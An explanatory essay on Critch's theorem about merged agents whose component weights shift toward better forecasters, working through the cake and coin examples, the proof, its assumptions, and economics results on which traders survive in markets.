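# Is belief-driven weight shifting in merged agents fair, and is it stable?

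## What is bet-like weight shifting, and why would a merged agent do it?

Bet-like weight shifting is a rule for an agent that acts on behalf of two parties who disagree about the facts and want different things. The agent starts by giving each party's interests some weight. Each time it observes something, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to the observation. Influence over what the agent does next therefore shifts toward the party that predicted better, as though the two had bet their influence on their beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that an agent must behave this way if no change to its plan could help one party without hurting the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

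Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two ways a pair of AIs might cooperate. If they trade, they have to keep bargaining and enforcing their agreements, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and give it all their information and assets. They then have to check only once, while building it, that it will pursue what they agreed. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* also describes merging as one way AIs might coordinate more easily than people can. The mathematics does not require the parties to be machines. Critch's own examples are two nations that consider deploying a powerful AI system together and a couple with a household robot, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, apply the same result to contracts, treaties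 and joint ventures.

### Terms

Each of the original parties is a component, and the single agent that acts for all of them is the merged agent. (The papers call the components "players" or "principals".) A component's values take the form of a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the component likes better, and its beliefs take the form of probabilities. Its expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times the probability the component gives it. Its prior is the set of probabilities it holds when it agrees to the merger, which reflect everything it has learned by then.

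A policy is a plan that specifies the merged agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history of observations and actions. When the merged agent compares actions, it multiplies each component's expected utility by a number called the component's weight. A weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities it multiplies, so doubling a component's utilities and halving its weight would not change how the merged agent acts.

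A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one component without being worse for another, where each component judges by its own beliefs. Because the components rely on their own beliefs, it matters when they judge. Judging a policy ex ante means judging it before anyone has observed the disputed events, and judging it ex post means judging it afterwards. A component's outside option is what it expects to get without the merger, or by leaving it. Writers on negotiation call this the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

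### The cake

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to find a cake and decide who gets it. The robot can give the whole cake to Alice or to Bob, or cut it in half. A whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, half a cake is worth 20, and no cake is worth 0. Neither cares how much the other gets. Because 20 is more than half of 30, both would rather have half the cake for certain than an even chance of getting all of it.

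Alice and Bob disagree only about what colour the cake will look to the robot's sensors. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of red and a 10% chance of green, and Bob's probabilities are the reverse. The colour doesn't affect the taste or anything else either of them cares about. Each knows what the other believes, and talking has not brought their probabilities closer.

Another policy would give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice calculates its expected value to her as 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob, who expects green, also calculates 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy to a guaranteed half of the cake.

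| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always split | 20 | 20 |
| Always give Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Always give Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Red: all to Alice. Green: all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Red: all to Bob. Green: all to Alice | 3 | 3 |

The agreement is a bet with cake as the stake. Critch and Russell compare it to two people betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer matters to neither of them until they bet, and then it decides who gets the money. Similarly, the colour would be irrelevant to a robot serving only Alice or only Bob, but it is the only thing a robot serving both has to look at.

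Each person expects 27 from the bet, more than from a split, but these expectations rest on contradictory probabilities and cannot both be right. Once the robot has looked, one person gets 30 and the other gets 0, the worst possible result. Their total is 30, whereas a split would have given them 40.

### Why fixed weights cannot do it

The obvious way to serve two people is to fix at the start how much each of them counts. Suppose the robot gives Alice a fixed weight r and Bob 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20r + 20(1 − r), which is 20 for every r. The cake's colour doesn't affect these scores, because neither utility function depends on it.

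So the robot does the same thing whatever it sees, except possibly at the cut-offs. If r is above 2/3, Alice gets the whole cake. If r is below 1/3, Bob does. In between, the robot cuts the cake in half and each of them gets 20. At the cut-offs, two options tie and the robot could let the colour break the tie, but Critch shows that this still doesn't match the bet. At r = 1/3 the tie is between a split and the whole cake for Bob, so Alice never gets more than half and her expected utility cannot exceed 20. At r = 2/3 the same holds for Bob. Every policy with fixed weights therefore leaves at least one of them strictly worse off, by that person's own beliefs, than the bet, which gives each of them 27.

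This conflicts with a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. As Danan, Gajdos and Tallon restate it in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, if individuals and society all rank gambles by expected utility, and society respects its members' unanimous preferences, then society's preferences amount to a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights in that sum are fixed. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler point out that the theorem assumes everyone faces the same gambles with the same odds, so people differ in what they want but not in what they expect. They find this restrictive because much real disagreement is between people who all want peace and prosperity but have different views on how to achieve them. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the theorem fails when beliefs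 differ, and later traced the problem to "spurious unanimity", where people agree on a choice because their differences over facts and values happen to cancel out.

In the cake example, if Bob shared Alice's 90% confidence in red, the bet would still be worth 27 to her but only 3 to him. Whatever colour the robot sees, the most total utility it can provide is 40, by splitting the cake. If Alice and Bob use the same probabilities, their expected utilities under any policy therefore add up to at most 40, so they cannot both exceed 20. The entire gain from 20 to 27 comes from their disagreement.

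### The rule

Critch's theorem covers any number of steps. At each step the merged agent receives an observation and then acts, and its actions may affect what it observes later. Write h for the history so far, w₁ and w₂ for the starting weights, and P₁(h) and P₂(h) for the probabilities that the two priors gave to the observations in h, taking the merged agent's own actions as given. Write E₁[U₁ | h, a] for the utility that component 1 expects after that history if the agent now takes action a and then follows the rest of the policy, and E₂[U₂ | h, a] likewise for component 2. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, the agent always picks an action a that maximises

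w₁ × P₁(h) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ × P₂(h) × E₂[U₂ | h, a].

The value of an action depends on what the agent will do later, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. This is why the papers call the result a recursion. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give the same formula with a shorter proof.

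The formula differs from a plain weighted sum in two respects. First, each component's expected utility is calculated from that component's own beliefs, so the merged agent never adopts a single view of the world. Second, each weight is multiplied by a factor, P₁(h) or P₂(h), that measures how well the component has predicted events so far. When the components hold the same beliefs, they have nothing to bet on. The factors are then equal and cancel, leaving Harsanyi's sum with constant weights, so his theorem is a special case of this formula.

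In the cake example, Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5. If the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, because she gave red a probability of 0.9. Bob gave it 0.1, so his weight becomes 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so we can rescale the weights to add up to one, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If the robot sees green, the numbers swap and Bob gets it, so the formula produces the same outcomes as the bet.

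It also finds when the bet stops being worthwhile. Suppose half a cake is worth a higher number s instead of 20. Alice and Bob each prefer the bet as long as s is below 27. After its observation, the robot has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so it compares 27 for giving the winner the whole cake with s for splitting it. It therefore also switches to splitting at 27.

The components need not be equally confident. In another of Critch's examples, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If the two start with equal weights, the Horsemen's arrival would multiply Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.2, leaving her with about 0.82 of the total and him with about 0.18. If the Horsemen don't appear, the factors would be 0.1 and 0.8, leaving her with about 0.11 and him with about 0.89. Bob stands to lose a little less than Alice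 because he was a little less sure. Over many observations the factors multiply together, so a component whose predictions are consistently worse can end up with very little weight.

By contrast, Dai's early sketch of merging, in a note at the end of his message, has the merged AI average the two priors, average the two utility functions, and then maximise expected utility in the ordinary way. A robot built this way would hold a single belief about the colour of the cake. Neither utility function depends on colour, so that belief wouldn't affect what the robot did, and with equal weights it would cut the cake in half every time. Alice and Bob would each get 20, and each would have preferred the bet.

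### The proof

Desai and colleagues remark that proving the theorem requires only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra. The one clever idea in the proof is to introduce an imaginary coin.

Each policy yields a pair of numbers, the utility that component 1 expects from it and the utility that component 2 expects. Critch allows the merged agent to draw a random number at the start and use it to choose between policies. If two pairs are attainable, then so is every point on the line segment between them, which makes the set of attainable pairs convex. Pareto-optimal policies lie on the upper edge of this set, and through any point on that edge there is a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some w₁ and w₂. Conversely, every policy that maximises such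 a sum is Pareto optimal, provided that both weights are above zero.

So far the weights are fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but this sum ranks whole policies before anything has happened, and it calculates each component's expectation using that component's own prior. We still need to work out how an agent with such a policy acts once observations come in.

A merged agent's best policies are the same as those of an ordinary agent, with one prior and one goal, that is uncertain about the result of a hidden coin toss. The coin is tossed before the start and comes up "1" with probability w₁ and "2" with probability w₂. The result determines which component's beliefs about the world are true and which component's utility function is the correct one to pursue. Since the ordinary agent has to act without seeing the coin, its expected utility from a policy is w₁ times what component 1 expects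 plus w₂ times what component 2 expects. A Pareto-optimal policy for the merged agent maximises the same sum.

It is well understood that a loner should update its beliefs on what it sees, by Bayes' rule, and at each step choose the action with the highest expected utility from there on. Beyond what each component is already unsure about, it is unsure only about how the coin fell. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "1" after history h is proportional to w₁ × P₁(h), and the probability of "2" is proportional to w₂ × P₂(h). Weighting each side's expected utility by these probabilities gives the theorem's formula. In the cake example, a robot that sees red becomes 90% confident that it lives in Alice's world, where the right action is to feed Alice.

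Critch calls the coin a fiction, and neither component has to believe in it. It ties a factual question to a question of value, as if evidence about colours could show whose wishes deserve to prevail. Alice and Bob keep their own values throughout and revise only their beliefs. Critch speculates, though, that a person whose behaviour roughly fitted such a mixture of outlooks might experience the shift in weights as discovering the answer to a moral question.

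We can also see the result without the coin. Before the robot looks, a slice of cake promised to Alice "if red" is worth nine times as much to her as the same slice promised "if green". For Bob it is the other way round. They can both gain by swapping as long as Bob has claims on red and Alice has claims on green. No such gains remain once the robot, after seeing either colour, weights their interests in proportion to the probabilities they gave that colour.

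Economists had been close to this for decades. *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* derives an optimal sequence of payouts for a syndicate in a special case, and finds that the group acts like an individual whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) asks which traders survive in the long run when their beliefs differ. It starts from the same fact about convex sets, and characterises every Pareto-optimal allocation as the maximum of a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch guessed that nobody had proved his theorem earlier because the people who study sequential decisions and the people who study disagreement had not met. That seems to give the economists too little credit. Critch's new contribution is to apply the idea to a single agent choosing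 actions, with influence over its choices replacing shares of consumption.

### Why components would want it

The theorem concerns the policies that components would choose if they missed no available gains, and Critch interprets it as a result about bets. If Alice and Bob would both still accept a bet that changes the merged agent's priorities, its policy is not yet Pareto optimal, so a Pareto-optimal policy already includes every such bet that the agent can settle.

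Critch argued to Filan that insisting on Pareto optimality makes the parties more likely to cooperate at all. Negotiators often do not know exactly how good the other side's alternatives are. If they settle on a plan that could be better for Bob without being worse for Alice, it may fall just short of what Bob could get elsewhere, and he may walk away when the improvement would have kept him. Making cooperation more likely is the main attraction for Critch, because he fears what powerful groups might do if they built rival AI systems in a hurry. But he does not recommend the rule. He told Filan that he takes the theorem as a description and sees "a lot of bad outcomes" in the dynamics it describes.

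The shifts in weight match the winnings of gamblers who follow the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to stake. *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* concludes that the components bet this way for the good of the coalition, because the bets keep the group at a Pareto optimum. The usual justification for the formula is that each further dollar matters less the more one has, but influence over a merged agent does not work like that. Most small changes in weight alter nothing, and then at some tipping point the agent's whole plan changes. A selfish gambler would ignore the harmless shifts and fight over the tipping points, rather than stake the Kelly amounts.

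The cake example does have tipping points, at weights of 1/3 and 2/3, so shifting Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would change nothing. But Alice and Bob never have to decide how much weight to stake. They choose between whole policies, and each has a selfish reason to prefer a policy worth 27 to one worth 20. The weights describe the policy they chose, and a shift that changes no action harms neither of them. The post is right, however, that Pareto optimality is a property of the whole arrangement. It does not guarantee that a given component gains from the arrangement, much less that the component will welcome each shift when it happens.

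### What the theorem takes for granted

Critch assumes that the components have common knowledge of the policy, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. He also assumes common knowledge of their beliefs, an assumption he and Russell call critical. Without it, an offer to bet is itself evidence. If Bob is eager to stake cake on green, Alice should wonder what he has seen. When their beliefs are common knowledge, Alice and Bob have already learned whatever they can from each other's opinions and still disagree.

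People dispute whether reasonable agents can end up there. Robert Aumann proved that people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior and have common knowledge of each other's current opinions. His theorem doesn't apply to Critch's setting, because the components there start from different priors. In the interview with Filan, Critch defends this as realistic, since people differ in their genes, their cultures and what they have had the chance to learn. But he also doubts that people ever have full common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people who argue about whether some policy will cause distress may find, if they talk for long enough, that they meant different things by "distress". Critch raised this doubt against Aumann, but it counts equally against applying his own theorem to human beings.

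When the assumption fails, the bet can look like a trap. Critch's example is the software used to record the interview. Suppose Filan knew that the company behind it was careless with people's privacy, and Critch agreed to use it without knowing this. Critch would have lost a bet against someone with inside information. He suggests in the 2017 paper that components might trade information first, with a less informed component giving up some starting weight in return for what the other knows, but he offers no procedure for doing so.

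The theorem also requires a merged agent that carries out the policy to the end. In the mathematics, the components choose a policy and then play no further part. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually continue to exist in the same world as their agent and may keep some control over it. They expect the result to lead to better contracts only if the principals "remained willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled".

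The framework also assumes that the merged agent remembers everything it has observed and knows the components' true priors and utility functions, although a component might gain by misreporting them. The components are assumed to be ideal Bayesians, whose beliefs change only when they observe something. People also change their minds by thinking, without new evidence, and Critch told Filan that he considers the framework's neglect of this a major shortcoming.

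### Where the weights start

The theorem determines how the weights change, but not their starting values. Critch points out that serving only Alice is also Pareto optimal, since any improvement for Bob would make Alice worse off. In the cake example, the formula gives the full range of possibilities.

| Alice's starting weight | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
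| Below 1/19 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Every row is Pareto optimal, and the components have to bargain over which one they get. Outside options narrow the choice. If Alice and Bob could each be sure of half a cake without the robot, neither would accept an expected utility below 20, and only the middle row of the five would satisfy both. The components can also agree to a mixture of two rows. At a starting weight of exactly 2/11, the robot is indifferent between the second and third rows, so the components could have it toss a coin at the outset to choose between them. The weights alone do not determine the odds of that toss. Critch lists respecting outside options and choosing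 an exact point among the problems he leaves unsolved.

Suppose that Alice and Bob settle on equal weights and the cake looks red. Bob gets nothing, under a policy that he valued at 27 a moment earlier. The fairness question is whether his consent, given when he expected to win, justifies this result now that he has lost. The stability question is whether Bob would have refused to merge if he had foreseen this result, and whether, having lost, he would try to reopen the deal or break it. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that losing parties "may be tempted to end cooperation". The two questions can have different answers. Bob might consider his loss entirely fair and still take half the cake if nobody could stop him. Or he might have no way out of a bargain that had exploited his mistake.

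## How much of a losing component's values survives?

After one red cake, Bob has a tenth of the total weight. If neither he nor Alice changed their opinion about colour, a second red cake would leave him with about 1.2% and a third with about 0.14%. So a losing component can quickly lose nearly all its influence. But this example assumes that Alice and Bob hold extreme opinions and ignore the evidence. A component that learns may stop losing weight, and one with little weight may still get some of what it wants.

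### The speed of the loss

Suppose instead that the robot watches a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Alice is certain that the chance of heads is 60%, and Bob is certain that it is 50%. They start with equal weights. Each head multiplies Alice's weight by 0.6 and Bob's by 0.5, which multiplies the odds between them (her weight divided by his) by 1.2. Each tail multiplies her weight by 0.4 and his by 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 0.8.

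Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying factors. Each head adds 0.182 to the natural logarithm of the odds in Alice's favour, and each tail subtracts 0.223. Since 60% of tosses are heads, the average change is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.020 nats per toss (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). After 100 tosses the log odds are typically about 2, which means odds of about 7.5 to 1. After 1,000 tosses they are about 20, which means odds of more than 500 million to 1.

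The general formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a forecast q is from the true probabilities p. It is the sum over outcomes of p × ln(p/q), and it equals zero only when the forecast is exactly right. If Alice forecasts p₁ and Bob forecasts p₂, the average change in the log odds per observation is

D(p‖p₂) − D(p‖p₁),

which is Bob's divergence from the truth minus Alice's. In the coin example hers is zero and his is 0.020. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, derive the same expression for the wealth of traders who bet against each other.

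This is an average, and luck matters a lot at first. Bob still has about an 18% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses, but less than a one in a thousand chance after 1,000. The size of Bob's error matters even more, because divergence grows roughly with its square. If he had been certain of 59% instead of 50%, the drift would be about 0.0002 nats per toss, and the odds would typically reach only 1.2 to 1 after 1,000 tosses.

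A component can win by being less wrong than the other. If a coin has a 60% chance of heads, and Alice is certain the chance is 70% while Bob is certain it is 50%, her divergence from the truth is 0.023 and his is 0.020. Bob would eventually take nearly all the weight, but only after tens of thousands of tosses in which either might be far ahead. When two components are equally wrong, the log odds between their weights have no drift. If the coin is fair, Alice is certain of 60% and Bob of 40%, the log odds wander up and down for ever. Blume and Easley show that for traders in this position, each one's share repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to the whole. A merged agent would serve Alice almost exclusively for a long time and then Bob, although neither was the better forecaster.

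None of these losses reduces a weight to zero. In the formula, a weight reaches zero only when a component gave zero probability to something that then occurred, and it stays there however well the component predicts later, because zero times anything is zero. Desai and colleagues did see a weight fall to zero in a small simulated grid world. Only forecasts of what the merged agent observes affect the weights. If Alice and Bob disagree about something that never affects the robot's sensors, neither loses weight over it.

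### When the components learn

Bob loses at a constant rate because he is certain of the coin's bias, so he learns nothing from the tosses. If he had been only 90% sure the bias was 50% and had given Alice's view the other 10%, he would have assigned any sequence of tosses at least a tenth of the probability she did. The odds against him could then never exceed 10 to 1, however long the robot watched.

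Components can also spread their belief over every possible bias. Statisticians often use priors called Beta distributions for this. Beta(1,1) treats all biases from 0 to 1 as equally likely, while Beta(2,2) favours biases near 0.5, with a density of 6x(1 − x) at bias x. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, a component that started with Beta(1,1) forecasts heads with probability 59.8%, and one that started with Beta(2,2) forecasts 59.6%. From then on, each toss multiplies both weights by nearly the same factor, so their ratio hardly changes.

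The ratio of the two components' weights settles at a value we can calculate in advance. The probability a prior gives to a long sequence is an average over all possible biases, weighted by the prior's density. With enough data, only biases close to the observed frequency contribute to that average, so the components differ only in how much prior density they put there. At a bias of 0.6, Beta(1,1) has a density of 1 and Beta(2,2) has a density of 6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.44. If they start with equal weights, Beta(1,1) therefore ends near 41% and Beta(2,2) near 59%.

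The following table gives the odds against the losing component when exactly 60% of the tosses are heads.

| Winner's prior | Loser's prior | After 100 tosses | After 1,000 tosses | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 60% | Certain of 50% | 7.5 to 1 | 560 million to 1 | Grows exponentially |
| Certain of 60% | 90% on 50%, 10% on 60% | 4.5 to 1 | 10 to 1 | Settles at 10 to 1 |
| Certain of 60% | Beta(1,1) | 8.2 to 1 | 26 to 1 | Grows ever more slowly |
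| Beta(2,2) | Beta(1,1) | 1.43 to 1 | 1.44 to 1 | Settles at 1.44 to 1 |

The third row shows that a component can still lose its share even if it learns the truth. The learner's forecasts approach 60% but are always slightly off, while its rival's are exact. The odds against the learner grow roughly with the square root of the number of tosses. Blume and Easley show more generally that when Bayesians all learn the truth, those with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly, and this is enough to shrink their share towards zero. A component can therefore lose its share because it considered more theories than a rival whose narrower set happened to include the right one.

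A component also doesn't regain lost weight by learning. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with simulations, follows a sceptic who initially expects heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects them 89% of the time. The coin's true bias is 65%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but the optimist's prior has given the observed sequence nearly 60 times as much probability as the sceptic's. If they were components with equal starting weights, the sceptic would now hold less than 2% of the total, and that share would stay small even though their forecasts nearly matched. Much of the loss comes early, as a head on the first toss would multiply the odds in the optimist's favour by eight.

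David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem about such convergence in 1962. If the second component considers possible every event that the first does, the first is certain that their forecasts of the entire future will eventually agree. If the reverse also holds, both are certain. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. It fails when Alice is certain of 60% and Bob of 50%, because each gives probability one to a long-run frequency that the other rules out.

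On its usual reading, the theorem describes only what a forecaster believes will happen, which may not be what happens, as *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out. Strictly, it also does not cover a coin with a fixed bias of 65%, because the sceptic and the optimist both gave zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly that value. For this case, QuantEcon relies on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which implies that both components' beliefs come to centre on the observed frequency. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* also proves a version of the first theorem that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. It constructs a betting strategy that succeeds against at least one of two forecasters unless their predictions converge. So if two components keep disagreeing, a gambler could show that at least one of them is a bad forecaster.

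### What each component expects to happen

A component that is losing weight doesn't expect to go on losing it. The odds against Alice are Bob's weight divided by hers. Each observation multiplies these odds by the probability Bob gave it divided by the probability Alice gave it. To average this factor under Alice's beliefs, we multiply each possible value by her probability for that observation and add the results. Her probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of Bob's, which is 1. Alice therefore expects the odds against her to stay the same on average, which makes them what mathematicians call a martingale under her beliefs.

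Alice's share of the total weight is 1/(1 + odds against her). Large odds against her cannot push her share below zero, while small odds bring it close to one, so her expected share is higher when the possible odds are more spread out around the same average. Before the first cake, she has half the weight. She expects a 90% chance of having 0.9 of it afterwards and a 10% chance of having 0.1, which averages to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and Bob expects the same average for himself.

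A component still expects to gain weight after a loss. If the first cake looks green, Alice has a tenth of the weight. If she still thinks the next one has a 90% chance of looking red, she expects her share to rise to about 0.45. In the coin example, Bob is down by more than 500 million to 1 after 1,000 tosses, but he believes the coin is fair, so he expects to recover at about 0.020 nats per toss and to draw level after roughly 1,000 more. He would be right if the coin did become fair at that point. His tiny weight therefore preserves a chance of recovery, but recovering would not undo anything irreversible that the agent did in the meantime.

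Components also consider large losses unlikely from the start. Ville's inequality, a standard bound on martingales, implies that Alice gives at most a 1% chance that the odds against her will ever grow a hundredfold, and that Bob gives at most a 1% chance that the odds against him will. Both can sincerely believe this, and if it happens to one of them, that component suffers a loss it thought it could almost ignore.

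### What a small weight can still obtain

How much a component gets for a given weight depends on the available actions. In the cake example, where the smallest slice is a half, a component gets nothing once its weight is below 1/3 of the total. In the coin example, Bob would typically reach that point after about 35 tosses, when the odds against him were only 2 to 1.

The loss is more gradual when the agent can divide a resource in any proportion and each component values an extra unit less the more it already has. Economists often describe this diminishing value with a utility function that has constant relative risk aversion g, where the utility of an amount c is c^(1−g)/(1 − g), or ln c when g is 1. The value of an extra unit falls faster when g is larger.

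Suppose the merged agent divides a fixed amount between two components with the same g. At the best division, moving a little from one to the other brings no gain, so weight times the value of an extra unit must be equal for both. The value of an extra unit is c^(−g), which gives

W₁ × c₁^(−g) = W₂ × c₂^(−g), and therefore c₁/c₂ = (W₁/W₂)^(1/g).

Here W₁ and W₂ are the current weights, after all the multiplications by P₁(h) and P₂(h). The next table gives the loser's share of the resource.

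| Odds against the loser | Linear utility (g = 0) | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 to 1 | 0 | 12% | 27% | 38% |
| 100 to 1 | 0 | 1% | 9% | 24% |
| 560 million to 1 | 0 | Under a millionth of 1% | 0.004% | 0.6% |

At weights of 100 to 1, the losing component can keep nearly a quarter of the resource or none of it, depending on the utility function. With linear utility it gets nothing even at 7.5 to 1, because every unit produces more weighted utility when the winner gets it. A higher g slows the loss but does not stop it. The loser keeps more when g is high because having too little is so bad for it, so a larger share does not make the loss mild.

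Some values also survive because the winner loses little when the merged agent acts on them. At odds of 100 to 1 in Alice's favor, the agent will still do something for Bob if he gains more than 100 times as much utility as Alice loses. If Alice has no use for the icing, Bob gets all of it at any weight above zero. If both want the same thing, neither loses anything from the shift in weight. A component's values are therefore almost entirely lost only when its weight is very small and its values directly conflict with the winner's.

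### Why the weights move like gamblers' money

A gambler who follows the Kelly criterion maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved that if everyone in a market bets this way, the price of a bet on an event equals the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If a bettor gave the event probability p and the price was m, their wealth is multiplied by p/m if the event occurs and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it does not. Everyone faces the same price, so relative wealth changes only through the probability each bettor gave to what happened. The weights of a merged agent's components follow the same rule.

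Suppose Alice and Bob have $50 each and bet on the colour of the cake. Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, so the market price of a bet on red is the average, 0.5. By the Kelly formula, Alice stakes (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 80% of her money on red, and Bob stakes 80% of his on green. If the cake looks red, Alice ends up with $90 and Bob with $10, the same ratio as their weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

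The match is exact because a Kelly bettor has logarithmic utility (g = 1), which makes each component's share of a resource equal to its share of the weight. Any other g would change how the money moves but not how the weights move.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 Kelly bettors, each with a fixed, randomly chosen estimate of an event's probability. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the bettors with estimates near two-thirds were the richest. Although no bettor had changed their estimate, the distribution of wealth closely matched the beliefs of a single Bayesian who had started with a uniform prior and seen the same 15 rounds.

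In return for the loser's decline, the group gets a limit on how far its forecasts can fall behind those of its best component, which an average with fixed weights doesn't provide. One way to score a forecaster is to add up −ln of the probability it gave to each thing that happened, so that lower totals are better. Whatever happens, the total for the average with shifting weights exceeds any component's total by at most ln(1/w), where w is that component's starting weight. If two components start with equal weights, their average can never fall more than ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, behind the better of them.

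### Which traders survive

Economists have studied the same process in markets. Many had long supposed that traders with wrong beliefs lose their money to traders with right ones and eventually lose their influence. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among traders who choose how much to save and who discount the future at the same rate, accurate traders prosper and inaccurate ones disappear from the market.

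Blume and Easley extended the result in 2006 to every Pareto-optimal allocation in an economy whose total resources stay within fixed limits. Their proof does not require a market, so it also covers a merged agent that divides such a resource among its components at each step, provided that the value of an extra unit grows without limit as a component's amount approaches zero. Whether a component survives depends only on its beliefs and its patience. In the simplest case, where observations are independent and beliefs fixed, we can score each component by taking the logarithm of its discount factor (the value of a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now) and subtracting its divergence from the truth. The consumption of any component without the highest score shrinks towards zero. Risk aversion doesn't enter the score, so a high g only delays the outcome.

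Patience can make up for bad forecasts. In the coin example, Bob's divergence reduces his weight relative to Alice's by about 2% per toss on average. If Alice's discount factor were more than about 2% below his, Bob would end up with nearly all the weight despite being wrong about the coin.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain why traders would agree to arrangements that may ruin them. When two traders are certain of different frequencies, each believes the infinite sequences the other expects have no chance of occurring. Each therefore agrees to receive nothing in those cases in return for more in the cases they expect themselves. At most one of them can be right, and the other is left with nothing.

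These results require complete markets, in which traders can bet on any event they disagree about. In a counterexample from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, two traders buy the same asset. One correctly expects it to double their money each period, while the other expects it to triple. No available bet would let the first profit from the second's mistake. The optimist saves more because they expect a higher return, and the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from a half in the first period to about 2.5% in the tenth. Limits on betting can therefore let the wrong trader win, as well as protect them from losses. A merged agent would face similar limits if its policy could not depend on some disputed events, and it would usually no longer be Pareto optimal. However, *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which restricting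 trade is desirable when beliefs differ.

The limit on total resources matters too. In a growing economy, traders with a low g have an advantage, because they still value extra units highly when everyone is rich. In the coin example, suppose Alice has a g of 4 and Bob a g of 2. By the survey's formula, if total resources grow by just over 1% per toss, Bob's share approaches the whole even though he is wrong. Growth can also make a shrinking share less serious. If both have a g of 2 and resources grow by 2% per toss, Bob's share falls towards zero, but the amount he receives still grows by about 1% per toss.

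The survey describes work by Condie on traders who consider a set of probability distributions and judge each plan by the distribution that is worst for it. Such a trader may survive by turning down every bet. If total resources are certain and the truth is among the distributions it considers, it can keep its share indefinitely, even against a rival whose beliefs are exactly right. If total resources are uncertain, someone has to carry the risk, and the cautious trader disappears whether it takes on the risk or leaves both the risk and its rewards to its rival.

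Later studies mostly confirm the main result but suggest that it has a drawback. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) allows traders to learn and to care about how much others consume, and finds that a single trader still survives in the long run. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* argues that selecting the most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging opposite errors. If Alice is certain that an event's probability is 70%, Bob is certain that it is 50%, and the truth is 60%, the equally weighted average of their forecasts is exactly right. Shifting weight to Bob, the slightly better forecaster, makes the average less accurate.

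Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) show in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* that a trader survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's. Regret is how far the logarithm of a trader's wealth falls below that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A trader can disappear even if its average regret per period falls to zero, which machine learning usually counts as success. This happens to the Beta(1,1) learner in the coin example when its rival knows the bias from the start.

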